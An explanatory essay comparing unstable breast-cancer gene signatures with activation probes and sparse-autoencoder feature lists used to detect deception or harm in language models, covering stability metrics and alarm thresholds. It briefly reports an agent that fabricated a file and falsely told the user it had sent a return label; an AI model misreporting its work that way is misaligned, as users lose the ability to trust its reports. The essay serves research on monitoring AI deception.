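# What unstable gene-expression signatures teach about building detectors of deception and harm in language models

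## Gene-expression signatures and detectors that read a model's activations

A gene-expression signature is a list of genes, with a rule for combining their measured activity, that predicts a patient's outcome. Cancer researchers began publishing them in the early 2000s, several for breast cancer. Some twenty years later, researchers who work on the safety of language models build classifiers of much the same form. These detectors read the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, and flag the text when the numbers resemble those from earlier cases of deception or harm. In both fields, researchers have thousands of measurements on each case but often few cases with a trustworthy label, and they have to pick out the measurements that matter. Genomics researchers ran into trouble with this first, and statisticians in the field worked out much of what had gone wrong.

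### What a microarray measures

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but each cell uses some of them heavily and others hardly at all. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of that RNA the gene's expression. A microarray measures the expression of thousands of genes at once. *Microarray Technology*, an explainer from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes a chip with thousands to millions of known fragments of genetic material on its surface. A laboratory bathes the chip in DNA or RNA from a tissue sample. Strands from the sample stick to the fragments they match, and a machine reads the light from the matched spots.

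Some chips work with two colours. As the *Review of Molecular Technologies for Investigating Canine Cancer* explains, the laboratory dyes the test sample one colour and a comparison sample another, puts equal amounts of both on the same chip and measures the light from each dye separately. The reading for a gene is then relative: how much of its RNA the tumour holds compared with the other sample. (Geneticists call the strands on the chip "probes". The probes that people train on language models are classifiers and have nothing to do with them.)

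### How researchers built a signature

The standard example is a signature of 70 genes that Laura van 't Veer and colleagues found by measuring 25,000 genes in around 100 breast tumours, as reported in a Genome Biology news item, *Breast cancer prognosis* (2002). *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) describes the steps. The comparison sample on every chip was a pool mixed from the study's own tumours, so the raw measurements for each tumour depended a little on which other tumours were in the study. Van 't Veer's team removed the genes whose expression barely varied, which left about 5,000, and drew 78 patients at random as a training set. For each gene, they computed the correlation between its expression and the outcome across those patients. An outcome was good if the patient stayed free of metastases (secondary tumours elsewhere in the body)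 for more than five years, and poor otherwise. They kept the 70 genes with the strongest correlations and fitted a classifier that used them to sort patients into good and poor prognosis. They tested it on the remaining 19 patients.

This procedure selects genes whose expression correlates with the outcome in the patients studied, and it doesn't require a theory of why tumours spread. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* calls this the top-down approach, in contrast to a bottom-up approach that starts from a biological hypothesis.

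Doctors wanted the test to help them decide which women needed chemotherapy or hormone treatment after surgery for early breast cancer. Many women receive such treatment in case tumour cells remain in the body, but most would have survived without it. The existing clinical guidelines did a poor job of separating patients who needed it from those who did not. A wrong decision either leaves a dangerous cancer untreated or gives a woman months of toxic drugs she does not need.

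*A gene expression signature as a predictor of survival in breast cancer* (van de Vijver, He and colleagues, 2002) reported that, in a larger group of 295 patients, ten-year survival was 94.5% among the 115 with the good signature and 54.6% among the 180 with the poor one. The signature is useful but far from certain for any one woman, because about half of the poor-signature group were still free of distant metastases at ten years, while about 15% of the good-signature group had developed them.

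### Lists that shared almost no genes

Other teams had built predictors for the same disease, and Ein-Dor and colleagues reported how many genes the lists shared. A list of 456 genes from Sørlie's group and a list of 231 from van 't Veer's group had 17 genes in common. Sørlie's list shared 2 genes with one from Ramaswamy's group, which had looked for genes that separate metastases from primary tumours.

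The 17 shared genes may be no more than chance would produce. Lists of 456 and 231 genes drawn at random from 25,000 would share about 4 (456 × 231 ÷ 25,000). But Van 't Veer's team chose from only the 5,000 or so genes whose expression varied, and if both lists had been drawn at random from those, they would have shared about 21 (456 × 231 ÷ 5,000). Of the 231 genes, 214 did not appear on the longer list.

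Yet each group's genes could distinguish patients who did well from patients who did badly. If a particular set of genes governs whether a tumour spreads, a second laboratory should find most of the same genes. Ein-Dor and colleagues showed that the list changed even within one dataset and one method, so differences in chips, patients and methods of analysis could not fully explain the mismatch. This instability was perhaps tolerable for a doctor who only wanted a prediction, but not for a biologist who hoped to learn the causes of metastasis from the list. People who build detectors for language models often want both a detector that works and an understanding of what triggers it.

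### What a detector reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. These numbers are the model's activations.

One reason to read a model's activations is that its reports to users can be false. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. One task was to forward a return label, but the attached file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. A user who saw only that report could not know it was false. Gao (2026) cautions in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read,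 so they cannot contain information that the full text lacks. They may still present the text's information in a form that a small classifier can extract with little compute.

Such a classifier, trained on activations to predict a label such as "deceptive", is a probe. Most probes are linear. For an activation vector x, a linear probe computes

score = w · x + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and shifts the total by a constant b. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Builders usually find w by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, match the labels as well as possible. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also tried a cruder method, the mass-mean probe. It takes the average activation over deceptive examples, subtracts the average over truthful ones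 and uses the difference as w.

A transcript has many tokens, so the designer of a detector also has to decide how to combine their scores. Zhang and colleagues took the highest score. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean. That work, done at Google DeepMind, informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model computes anyway, so they add almost no computation.

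### Features and feature lists

A probe direction spreads its weight over thousands of coordinates, and people seldom find a clear meaning in any single one. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it works in two steps:

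f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first step turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector f, in which the function σ sets nearly every entry to zero. The second step uses the remaining entries to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training penalises both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the number of non-zero entries in f. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions in the model's activation space. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and the matching number in f is its activation on a given text. Lieberum and colleagues published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, ranging from 16,384 to about a million features.

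Once a builder has features, they can proceed much as van 't Veer's team did. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) computed each feature's average activation on the positive and negative training examples and ranked the features by the difference between these averages. They then fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks features by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's firing reduces uncertainty about the label, and keeps the top 1, 20 or 100.

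Detectors built from lists of SAE features are not more accurate than ordinary probes. Over 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE-based probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from slightly lowered average performance. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features and raw activations did about equally well on deception. But a researcher can interpret a feature list by looking up the texts on which each chosen feature fires. This makes the list more like a gene signature than an ordinary probe is, and researchers would be disappointed in the same way if the next list looked different.

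In a hypothetical example, a builder has a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of a model and a few hundred transcripts labeled "deceptive" or "honest". The builder runs the transcripts through the model and the SAE and records each feature's average activation on each transcript. The builder then ranks the features by the difference between their deceptive and honest averages, keeps the top 100 and fits a classifier to them. There are more than 10²⁶³ ways to choose 100 features out of 16,384. If a second builder picked 100 at random, the two lists would share 0.6 features on average (100 × 100 ÷ 16,384). If the list overlap (the share of items that two lists of equal length have in common) were 10%, the builders would share 10 features, about sixteen times the number expected by chance, but each would still have 90 features to explain that the other did not select.

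### From a score to an alarm

Acting on a score requires a threshold. In the deployment that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the model's normal answer. Here, a detector means a probe, or a rule over a list of features, together with its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also bothers more honest users. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

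Researchers often prefer a summary that needs no threshold, the AUROC. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a deceptive transcript with an honest one, and the deceptive transcript has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

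A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for outright false claims that reached an AUROC of 0.979 on real agent runs. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained such claims (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at 2% false alarms and all of them at 5%. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few positive runs. The probe also read the activations of a second, openly available model that was fed the transcripts, rather than those of the model that had made the claims.

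The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn, and their runs averaged 16 turns. Gao calculates that if each check has false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, a harmless task with n checks sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten checks. By the same formula, 1% per turn would become about 15% over 16 turns.

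### How the two fields correspond

| Genomics | Detectors for language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Transcript | Loosely: a builder can produce transcripts on demand |
| Gene | Feature of an SAE | Loosely: training creates the features |
| Expression of a gene in a tumour | Activation of a feature on a transcript | Well |
| Outcome, such as metastasis within five years | Label, such as "deceptive" | Loosely: a person or a model has to judge the label |
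| Signature | Feature list with its classifier, or a probe direction | Well for the list; a probe direction selects nothing and weights every coordinate |
| Cohort, a group of patients studied together | Dataset of transcripts collected in one way | Well |
| Measuring platform: chip, dyes, laboratory | Extraction procedure: layer, token positions, averaging, numerical precision | Well |

The last row is less forced than it may look, because a computer does not always return exactly the same numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and varied only how many texts the hardware processed together and how precisely it rounded. When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they read text that the model was generating, and the rounding had changed the model's words, 12.9% changed. Most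 of this did not show in the probes' average accuracy, only in verdict agreement, the share of individual cases on which two detectors, or two runs of one detector, give the same answer.

### Where the correspondence fails

Every case in van 't Veer's training set required a woman with a tumour and years of follow-up. Transcripts cost almost nothing, and a builder who needs more cases than genomics ever had can often get them within a day. DolusChat, from which Moustafa and colleagues drew training examples, holds about 65,000 transcripts, split roughly evenly among fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. But Zhang and colleagues found so few real examples of concealment and evasive wording that they had a model write artificial ones from 12 scenario templates, and their test on real runs contained only 39 positives. A thousand dialogues written from 12 templates provide fewer independent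 cases than a thousand patients, and their labels can be less certain than a recorded metastasis.

A gene is also the same gene in every study, so it makes sense to count how often BUB1, whose expression goes with poor survival in the breast-cancer data, appears on published lists. An SAE's features depend on the training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, can learn different features, and feature 9,000 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 9,000 in the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore repeats its classification tests on SAEs from five seeds. In the example with 16,384 features, two builders who share a dictionary can compare their lists by feature number. If each trained a separate SAE, they first have to work out which features correspond, for instance by comparing the directions in W_dec, and some features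 may have no counterpart. Probe directions avoid this problem if both probes read the same layer of the same model, because the coordinates are then the same.

Those coordinates last only as long as the model does. Human genes didn't change between 2002 and the later studies, so researchers could test whether a signature found at one hospital still worked at another. Companies retrain and replace their models, and a new version may arrange its activations differently. Gao treats monitors becoming outdated after a model update as a separate transfer problem.

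## Why gene lists differed while their predictions agreed

Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalyzed van 't Veer's data to find out why gene lists were unstable even within a single study. They kept 96 patients and 5,852 genes and repeated one selection method many times, changing only which patients were in the training set.

### Many genes, small differences, noisy measurements

Many more than 70 genes were correlated with survival. Shuffling the outcomes among the patients 100,000 times showed how often chance produced a correlation as strong as each gene's real one. At a threshold where about 10% of the genes that pass should be flukes, 1,234 genes passed. A list of 70 can include only about one in 18 of them.

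The strongest correlations lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so very small differences determined which of hundreds of genes ranked in the top 70. To estimate the sampling noise, Ein-Dor and colleagues split the patients into separate groups and measured how much each gene's correlation varied from group to group. With 96 patients, they could do this directly for groups of up to 48, and they extrapolated to the training-set size of 77, where the noise was about 0.1. The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), gives nearly the same figure for r = 0.4 and n = 77.

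Suppose one gene has a true correlation of 0.40 and another 0.35. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.1, the difference between them has an error of about 0.14, so the weaker gene ranks higher in about 36% of studies. When more than a thousand genes are ranked this way, the order depends heavily on chance. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that even genes ranked around 1,000th had a non-negligible chance of reaching the top 70 in another training set.

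### Overlapping patients make a list look stable

One version of the experiment repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and listed the top 70 genes each time. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, or 48%. Two random lists would share fewer than one gene on average (70 × 70 ÷ 5,852), so this overlap is far above chance.

But any two groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 people must share at least 58 (77 + 77 − 96). If a gene looks too strong in those 58 by chance, it looks too strong in both groups and gets onto both lists. The 48% therefore describes what happens when a laboratory replaces up to a quarter of its patients, and it is a poor guide to what a second hospital would find.

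To imitate drawing new groups of patients from a population that resembles the 96, Ein-Dor and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws patients with replacement, so that one patient can appear several times and another not at all. The overlap fell to 12.2 genes, or 17%. Even this probably overstates the overlap between lists from separate groups of patients. A bootstrap draw of 77 contains about 53 different patients, and two draws have about 30 of them in common. All the draws also come from the same 96 people, so they share any peculiarities of that group.

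The overlap is lower still when the gene lists come from separate groups of patients. Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer...*, put the typical overlap at 2–3%, compared with 1% by chance, when researchers rank about 10,000 genes on about 100 patients and keep the top 100. The 2–3% figure comes from later work on how many patients it takes to produce a stable list.

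Someone building a detector from SAE features can easily make the same mistake by training on several random 80% samples of the transcripts and reporting how similar the feature lists are. Those samples share most of their transcripts. Even two samples with no transcript in common can share chance patterns if a model wrote both from the same dozen scenario templates. Splitting by template, or preferably by dataset, is a better test of whether another builder would find the same features.

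### Lower-ranked genes predicted about as well

The instability of the lists matters more because some sets of lower-ranked genes predicted as well as the top 70. Using van 't Veer's original training set, Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes, cut the ranking into consecutive blocks of 70, and built a classifier from each block. Seven of the lower blocks produced classifiers as good as the one from the top 70, including the block of genes ranked 701 to 770.

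The test set had only 19 patients, so each patient accounted for about five percentage points of accuracy, and a tie between two classifiers is weak evidence that they are equally good. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 1,000 random splits of the patients. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower-ranked block did as well as or better than the top 70 genes on both the training and the test patients. The average number of such blocks was about four.

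Some of the genes in those lower blocks have known roles in cancer. NRAS, which can drive tumour growth when overactive, ranked 260th. IL-6, which helps tumour cells avoid dying, ranked 502nd. A researcher who looked for drug targets only among the top 70 genes would have missed both.

### A worked example: noisy copies of one signal

Redundancy can produce all of these results together. Imagine that one hidden property of a tumour, such as how fast its cells divide, largely determines whether it spreads, and that many genes reflect this property imprecisely. Call the property z and give it a variance of 1. Suppose that 1,000 genes each measure it with an independent error of variance 4:

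xᵢ = z + eᵢ.

Suppose also that z has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Each gene then has a correlation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with z and 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 with the outcome, so no gene predicts the outcome better than any other. A correlation of 0.36 is within the range that Ein-Dor and colleagues found.

Two laboratories now study 77 patients each and keep the 70 genes with the strongest measured correlations. Since all the true correlations are equal, chance determines which genes are chosen, and the two lists share about 5 genes (70 × 70 ÷ 1,000). Selection also inflates the chosen genes' correlations. With noise of 0.1, they are roughly 0.5 or more in the laboratory's own patients, but 0.36 in other patients.

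Yet the lists give similar scores. When a laboratory averages k genes, the signal z stays as it was and the variance of the error shrinks to 4/k. For two lists with no genes in common, the correlation between their scores is

1 / (1 + 4/k).

The table below shows the implications for lists of different lengths. Its last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that each laboratory labels the higher-scoring half of patients high-risk.

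| Genes in each list | Correlation of the score with outcome | Correlation between the two scores | Patients given the same label by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 70 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 90% |

In this example, two 70-gene lists with no genes in common are almost interchangeable as predictors. They give opposite labels to one patient in ten, mostly patients whose scores lie near the cut-off. Every gene is equally important here, so neither laboratory could use its list to find the more important ones.

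Real genes are less uniform than this. Their errors are not independent, some follow z more closely than others, and a tumour has more than one property that matters. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggested another reason for the fluctuations. Patients may fall into hidden subgroups, each with its own "master" gene that controls whether the tumour spreads. Such a gene would correlate strongly with outcome inside its subgroup and weakly elsewhere, so its rank would depend on how many subgroup members were in the training set. It might never reach the top of a ranking based on all patients, no matter how large the sample. Similarly, if several kinds of deception are pooled under one label, a feature that matters a great deal for one kind could rank low overall.

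### Four of five signatures agreed on the same patients

If redundancy explains why the gene lists differed, signatures with different genes should classify the same patients in much the same way. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* by applying five published predictors to the same 295 tumours. Four of the five separated patients who did well from those who did badly, and those four mostly put the same tumours in the poor-outcome groups.

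Two of the four, the 70-gene signature (sold as MammaPrint) and the recurrence score (sold as Oncotype DX), were on their way into clinical use. They have only one gene in common, SCUBE2, but they agreed on 239 of the 295 tumours (81%). About 53% agreement would be expected by chance, given how many tumours each classifies as high-risk.

The predictor that failed was a ratio of two genes. Fan and colleagues point out that a model with only two genes is far more sensitive to technical differences between measuring platforms than a model with many. The worked example suggests the same, because averaging only two noisy readings leaves most of the error in place. Fan and colleagues also combined three of the successful predictors by majority vote, and the result was no better than each gave alone. We would expect this if each list had already averaged away most of its error and all three followed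 the same signal.

Fan and colleagues concluded that overlap between gene lists is a bad measure of reproducibility and that researchers should compare how individual patients are classified. The conclusion is sound, but easy cases raised the agreement between the two tests to 81%. Of the 295 tumours, 70 lacked the oestrogen receptor, a protein through which the hormone oestrogen makes cells grow. Such tumours tend to be aggressive, and the recurrence score put 69 of them in its high-risk group. Among the 225 tumours that had the receptor, where doctors find the decision harder, agreement was only 77%.

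The oncologist Joyce O'Shaughnessy raised two further problems in an editorial, as Patient Care Online reported in *Genetic Tests Generally Agree on Breast Cancer Prognosis* (2006). Some of the 295 patients had been in the training data for three of the predictors, which makes those predictors look more accurate than they are. Only some of the patients had received chemotherapy or hormone treatment, so the outcomes reflected treatment as well as the tumour.

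### Commercial tests often disagreed about individual patients

Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008) found similar data less reassuring. In *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures*, they applied nine signatures to a large collection of tumours. The signatures performed very similarly as predictors, but all nine agreed on only 322 of 724 patients (44%). The researchers then applied five signatures to the 295 tumours that Fan's team had used, and all five agreed on just 42%.

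Part of the gap between 81% and 42% comes from the number of tests compared. Suppose each of five tests independently departs from a common verdict on 10% of patients. Any two of them agree on 82% of patients, but all five agree on only 59%. Unanimous agreement becomes less common with each added test, so an agreement figure means little without the number of tests.

Fan's and Reyal's teams reconstructed the signatures from research data, whereas OPTIMA prelim, the pilot stage of a British trial of test-guided chemotherapy, used the real products. In *Comparing Breast Cancer Multiparameter Tests in the OPTIMA Prelim Trial*, Bartlett, Bayani and colleagues (2016) ran five clinical tests on tumours from 302 women with oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer. Two of the tests measured proteins and the rest measured gene expression. All five agreed on 119 tumours (39.4%), putting 93 in the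 low or intermediate group and 26 in the high-risk group. For about half of the remaining 60.6%, four of the five tests agreed. Two of the tests gave no result for some tumours (45 for one and 31 for the other), so the 60.6% may include missing results as well as real disagreements.

Bartlett and colleagues report the agreement between pairs of tests as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their values ranged from 0.33 to 0.60. Fan's counts for the 70-gene signature and the recurrence score give a kappa of 0.59 for all patients and 0.54 for receptor-positive patients. The two studies therefore found broadly similar levels of agreement, although readers have taken one as good news and the other as bad news.

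Differences in cut-offs explain some of the disagreement. Oncotype DX placed 82.1% of the tumours below its high-risk threshold and MammaPrint placed only 61.4% below its own, so the two had to differ on at least a fifth of the tumours, however similar their underlying scores. But cut-offs can't explain all of it. In *Comparison of risk classification between EndoPredict and MammaPrint*, both tests called half of the 40 tumours high-risk, yet they agreed on only 72.5%. Bartlett and colleagues also saw no sign that the tests agreed better at the extremes of their ranges. Noisy measurements of one signal should disagree mainly near the threshold, so this result is evidence against redundancy as a complete explanation.

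*Molecular Drivers of Oncotype DX, Prosigna, EndoPredict, and the Breast Cancer Index* (Buus, Sestak and colleagues, 2020) compared the molecular scores of four commercial tests on 785 tumours and measured how much of the variation in each score could be explained by genes tied to cell division and by genes tied to oestrogen. For Prosigna, the cell-division genes accounted for 72.5% of the variation and the oestrogen genes for 0.6%. For Oncotype DX, the figures were 19.4% and 59.1%. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.32. The two tests mainly measure different signals, both of which help to predict recurrence.

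The women in that study took hormone treatment for five years. In earlier work on the same patients, the oestrogen genes were no longer informative after treatment ended, and Oncotype DX predicted much less well between years five and ten, while the other three tests continued to separate patients by risk. Two predictors can therefore perform about equally well under one set of conditions but differ in accuracy when conditions change. If two deception probes are equally accurate on the same dataset, cases where they disagree are an early sign that they may be measuring different things.

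A test can be useful even if it disagrees with competing tests. The ASCO Post reported results from the main OPTIMA trial of Prosigna in *Phase III Trial Shows Noninferiority for Test-Guided Chemotherapy Decisions* (2026). The trial randomly assigned 4,429 patients either to chemotherapy or to test-guided treatment, in which only those with high Prosigna scores were to receive chemotherapy. Among patients with low scores, 93.7% of the test-guided group were alive and free of invasive breast cancer at five years, against 94.9% of the group assigned to chemotherapy. The difference was within the margin set in advance. Most patients in the test-guided group had low scores and could skip chemotherapy. The trial established that following Prosigna is safe for patients like these, but not which test is right when two disagree about the same patient.

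### Whether different lists capture the same biology

Defenders of the signatures also argued that the lists contained different genes from the same biological processes. If so, a researcher could learn about the disease from any of the lists.

Drier and Domany tested this on two well-known lists, van 't Veer's 70 genes and a 76-gene list from a Rotterdam group. They chose these lists because their makers had used little or no biological knowledge to select the genes. A list built from cell-division genes would point to cell division simply because of how it was made. They used enrichment analysis, which takes each process in a public catalogue and compares the number of listed genes involved in it with the number expected in a random list.

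The catalogue has well over a thousand processes, many of them overlapping, so some will look enriched by luck. After a standard correction for this, only DNA replication was enriched in both lists, and only at a threshold that allows 31% false discoveries. Drier and Domany then dropped the correction and found 18 processes enriched in both. Among 5,000 pairs of random lists, only 1.5% shared at least 18, which suggests that the two signatures had more in common than chance would explain.

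Most of the 18 processes involved cell division, so Drier and Domany removed the genes whose expression followed a known marker of cell division and repeated the analysis. One or two shared processes remained, no more than random lists would produce. They repeated this with three different markers and got the same result. Cell division was the only thing the two lists demonstrably shared, and doctors had known that it predicts outcome long before microarrays were available.

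Drier and Domany acknowledge that one gene may be enough to represent a process, and that enrichment analysis would miss it, though they doubt that one gene could represent anything complex. Shortening the lists also makes any remaining overlap harder to detect, so the lack of evidence for further shared biology does not prove that there is none.

Reyal and colleagues had reported a broader range of processes, but they first added to each signature every gene whose expression closely tracked that of one of its members, which roughly tripled the lists. Before this enlargement, no measured sequence appeared in more than four of the seven signatures they compared. Afterwards, 72 appeared in at least five, and these too were mainly related to cell division. Drier and Domany object that the enlarged lists describe the data from which the signatures came, and that the broader processes can't be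 found in the published genes. Both teams agree on cell division, and the enlargement is good evidence of redundancy because lists that shared few genes had many closely correlated genes in common.

Earlier claims that the gene lists shared biology had simpler faults. One group tested 304 processes at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, which could produce about 15 false hits per list. Another calculated the probability of finding more genes than it had found, instead of the standard probability of finding at least as many. For one process with a single gene on the list, this reduced the probability from 0.035 to 0.0005.

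A builder who notices that the descriptions of two feature lists both mention, say, persuasion is making the uncorrected comparison. Removing the obvious shared signal helps. If both lists contain features for fiction and role-play because the deceptive training examples were role-played, the builder can drop those features and see whether the lists still have anything in common.

### Two questions to keep apart

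Ein-Dor and colleagues distinguished building a prognostic tool from finding the genes that control metastasis. Someone building detectors for language models likewise has two tasks, detecting deception or harm and finding what inside the model controls it.

One goal is to make a detector that works. The evidence for this is how many real deceptions it catches, at an acceptable rate of false alarms, on transcripts that weren't used to choose its features. An unstable feature list doesn't count against the detector, because a detector with many redundant features can work even if they were chosen partly by luck.

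A second goal is to find out what causes the deceptive behaviour, but a detector's accuracy is very little evidence about the cause. The genes ranked 701 to 770 predicted as well as the top 70, so predictive accuracy could not identify which genes mattered. A feature in a language model may rank high because it drives the deception, because it responds to something else that does, or because the deceptive transcripts in one dataset share a topic.

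Cancer researchers could not switch off genes in their patients to test which ones caused the disease, but someone building a deception detector can suppress a feature while the model runs and see whether the model still deceives. Redundancy can mislead this test too. If thirty features carry the same signal, suppressing one may change nothing even though the signal matters, and the builder would wrongly conclude that the feature is not a cause.

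## Measuring whether two detectors agree

Two people who build deception detectors for the same model can compare the detectors' selected features, probe directions, or classifications of individual transcripts. The detectors can agree on one of these measures and disagree on another.

### Overlap between feature lists

If two lists of k features share r features, their list overlap is r/k. Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides r by the number of different features across both lists. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses this index for models built from hospital records. Two 100-feature lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 10% but a Jaccard index of 10/190, or 5.3%, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

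Overlap also depends on the length of the lists. Fury, Batliwalla and colleagues, in *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, ranked 22,283 gene measurements in studies of three autoimmune diseases and compared the top of each ranking. Very short lists often had no genes in common, and the overlap was necessarily complete once the lists included all 22,283 measurements. The researchers also computed a p-value, the chance that two random lists would share at least as many genes. It changed a lot even between lists of 10 and lists of 500, so a p-value for overlap means little if researchers choose the list length arbitrarily.

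With SAE features, the overlap between two rankings can fall as the lists get longer. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a study of how Google's Gemma 2 9B model refuses requests, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ranked an SAE's roughly 16,000 features in two ways, using the same prompts. One ranking used differences between average activations, and the other used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. The two top-10 lists shared 50% of their features, but the two top-500 lists shared only 16%. Random lists would share about 0.06% and 3%, respectively.

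This disagreement comes entirely from the choice of method. Khindkar and Povarova had only ten prompts per category and 3,584 coordinates, and they point out that any linear classifier can then separate the prompts perfectly. Many directions fit equally well, so two methods will usually pick different ones. A second team using its own prompts would add sampling noise. Even so, features from both rankings had distinct effects on two kinds of refusal when the researchers intervened on them.

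### Correcting the overlap for chance

Ludmila Kuncheva's consistency index, from 2007, subtracts the overlap that random lists would have. For two lists of k features chosen from n, with r in common, *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives it as

I = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

Two lists of k features, each drawn at random from the same n features, share k²/n on average. Kuncheva's index subtracts this number from the observed overlap, then divides the result by its largest possible value, k − k²/n. The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. With more than two lists, researchers average it over all pairs. Kuncheva suggested treating values above 0.5 as high stability.

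The correction makes little difference when the lists are short compared with the pool. For Ein-Dor's lists of 70 genes out of 5,852, it lowers the overlaps of 0.48 and 0.17 by about 0.01 each. It matters more for long lists. Two random lists of 4,000 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would overlap by 24% on average, so an observed overlap of 30% gives an index of only 0.07.

The index also depends on which features are included in the pool. Suppose two builders each choose 100 features from a dictionary of 16,384 and share 10. The index is 0.09, well above chance. But if only 1,000 features ever fire on their transcripts, neither builder could have chosen any of the others. With n = 1,000, two random choices would share 10 features on average, so the index is 0. The pool should therefore include only the features that the selection method could have picked.

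Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, and many selection methods produce lists of varying length. Nogueira and colleagues published a more general measure in 2018. For M lists, let p_f be the share of lists that include feature f, and let k̄ be the average list length. The variance of each feature's selection is

s_f² = (M / (M − 1)) × p_f (1 − p_f),

and the stability is

Φ = 1 − (average of s_f² over all n features) / ((k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)).

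A feature's variance is zero if it appears on every list or on none, and highest if it appears on half of them. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce.

Suppose three builders choose from ten features and get the lists {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. Feature 1 is on every list and features 7 to 10 are on none, so their variances are zero. Features 2 to 6 each have a variance of 1/3, so the average over all ten is 1/6. The denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and Φ is 1 − 0.167/0.21, or about 0.21. When all lists have the same length, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs.

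By one count, researchers had proposed at least 16 stability measures by then. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) adopted Nogueira's measure because it alone had all five properties that Nogueira and colleagues required. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists four of them: the measure must work for lists of any length, have fixed upper and lower limits, correct for chance, and behave properly when all the lists are identical. The fifth is that stability must fall whenever the average selection variance rises. Nogueira's measure also comes with confidence intervals and a test for comparing two selection methods, as *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) notes. But the interval depends on the lists used to compute it. If those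 lists come from heavily overlapping samples, a narrow interval can mislead a builder about what another team would find.

Measures that don't correct for chance can greatly overstate agreement. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which selects small sets of test questions, reports Nogueira's measure alongside Hamming stability, the share of items that two selections either both include or both leave out. Because items left out of both count as agreement, two lists of 100 features from 16,384 with nothing in common would have a Hamming stability of 98.8%.

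Correcting for chance does not solve the problem of redundancy. In the earlier example of 1,000 noisy copies of one signal, two lists of 70 genes overlap only by chance, so Kuncheva's index is about 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.95. A low index is therefore poor evidence that two detectors behave differently, though it is good evidence that their builders would write different explanations.

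### The angle between two probes

Probes have no lists to compare. Researchers usually compare two probe directions u and v by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, so even a modest cosine shows that two probes have something in common.

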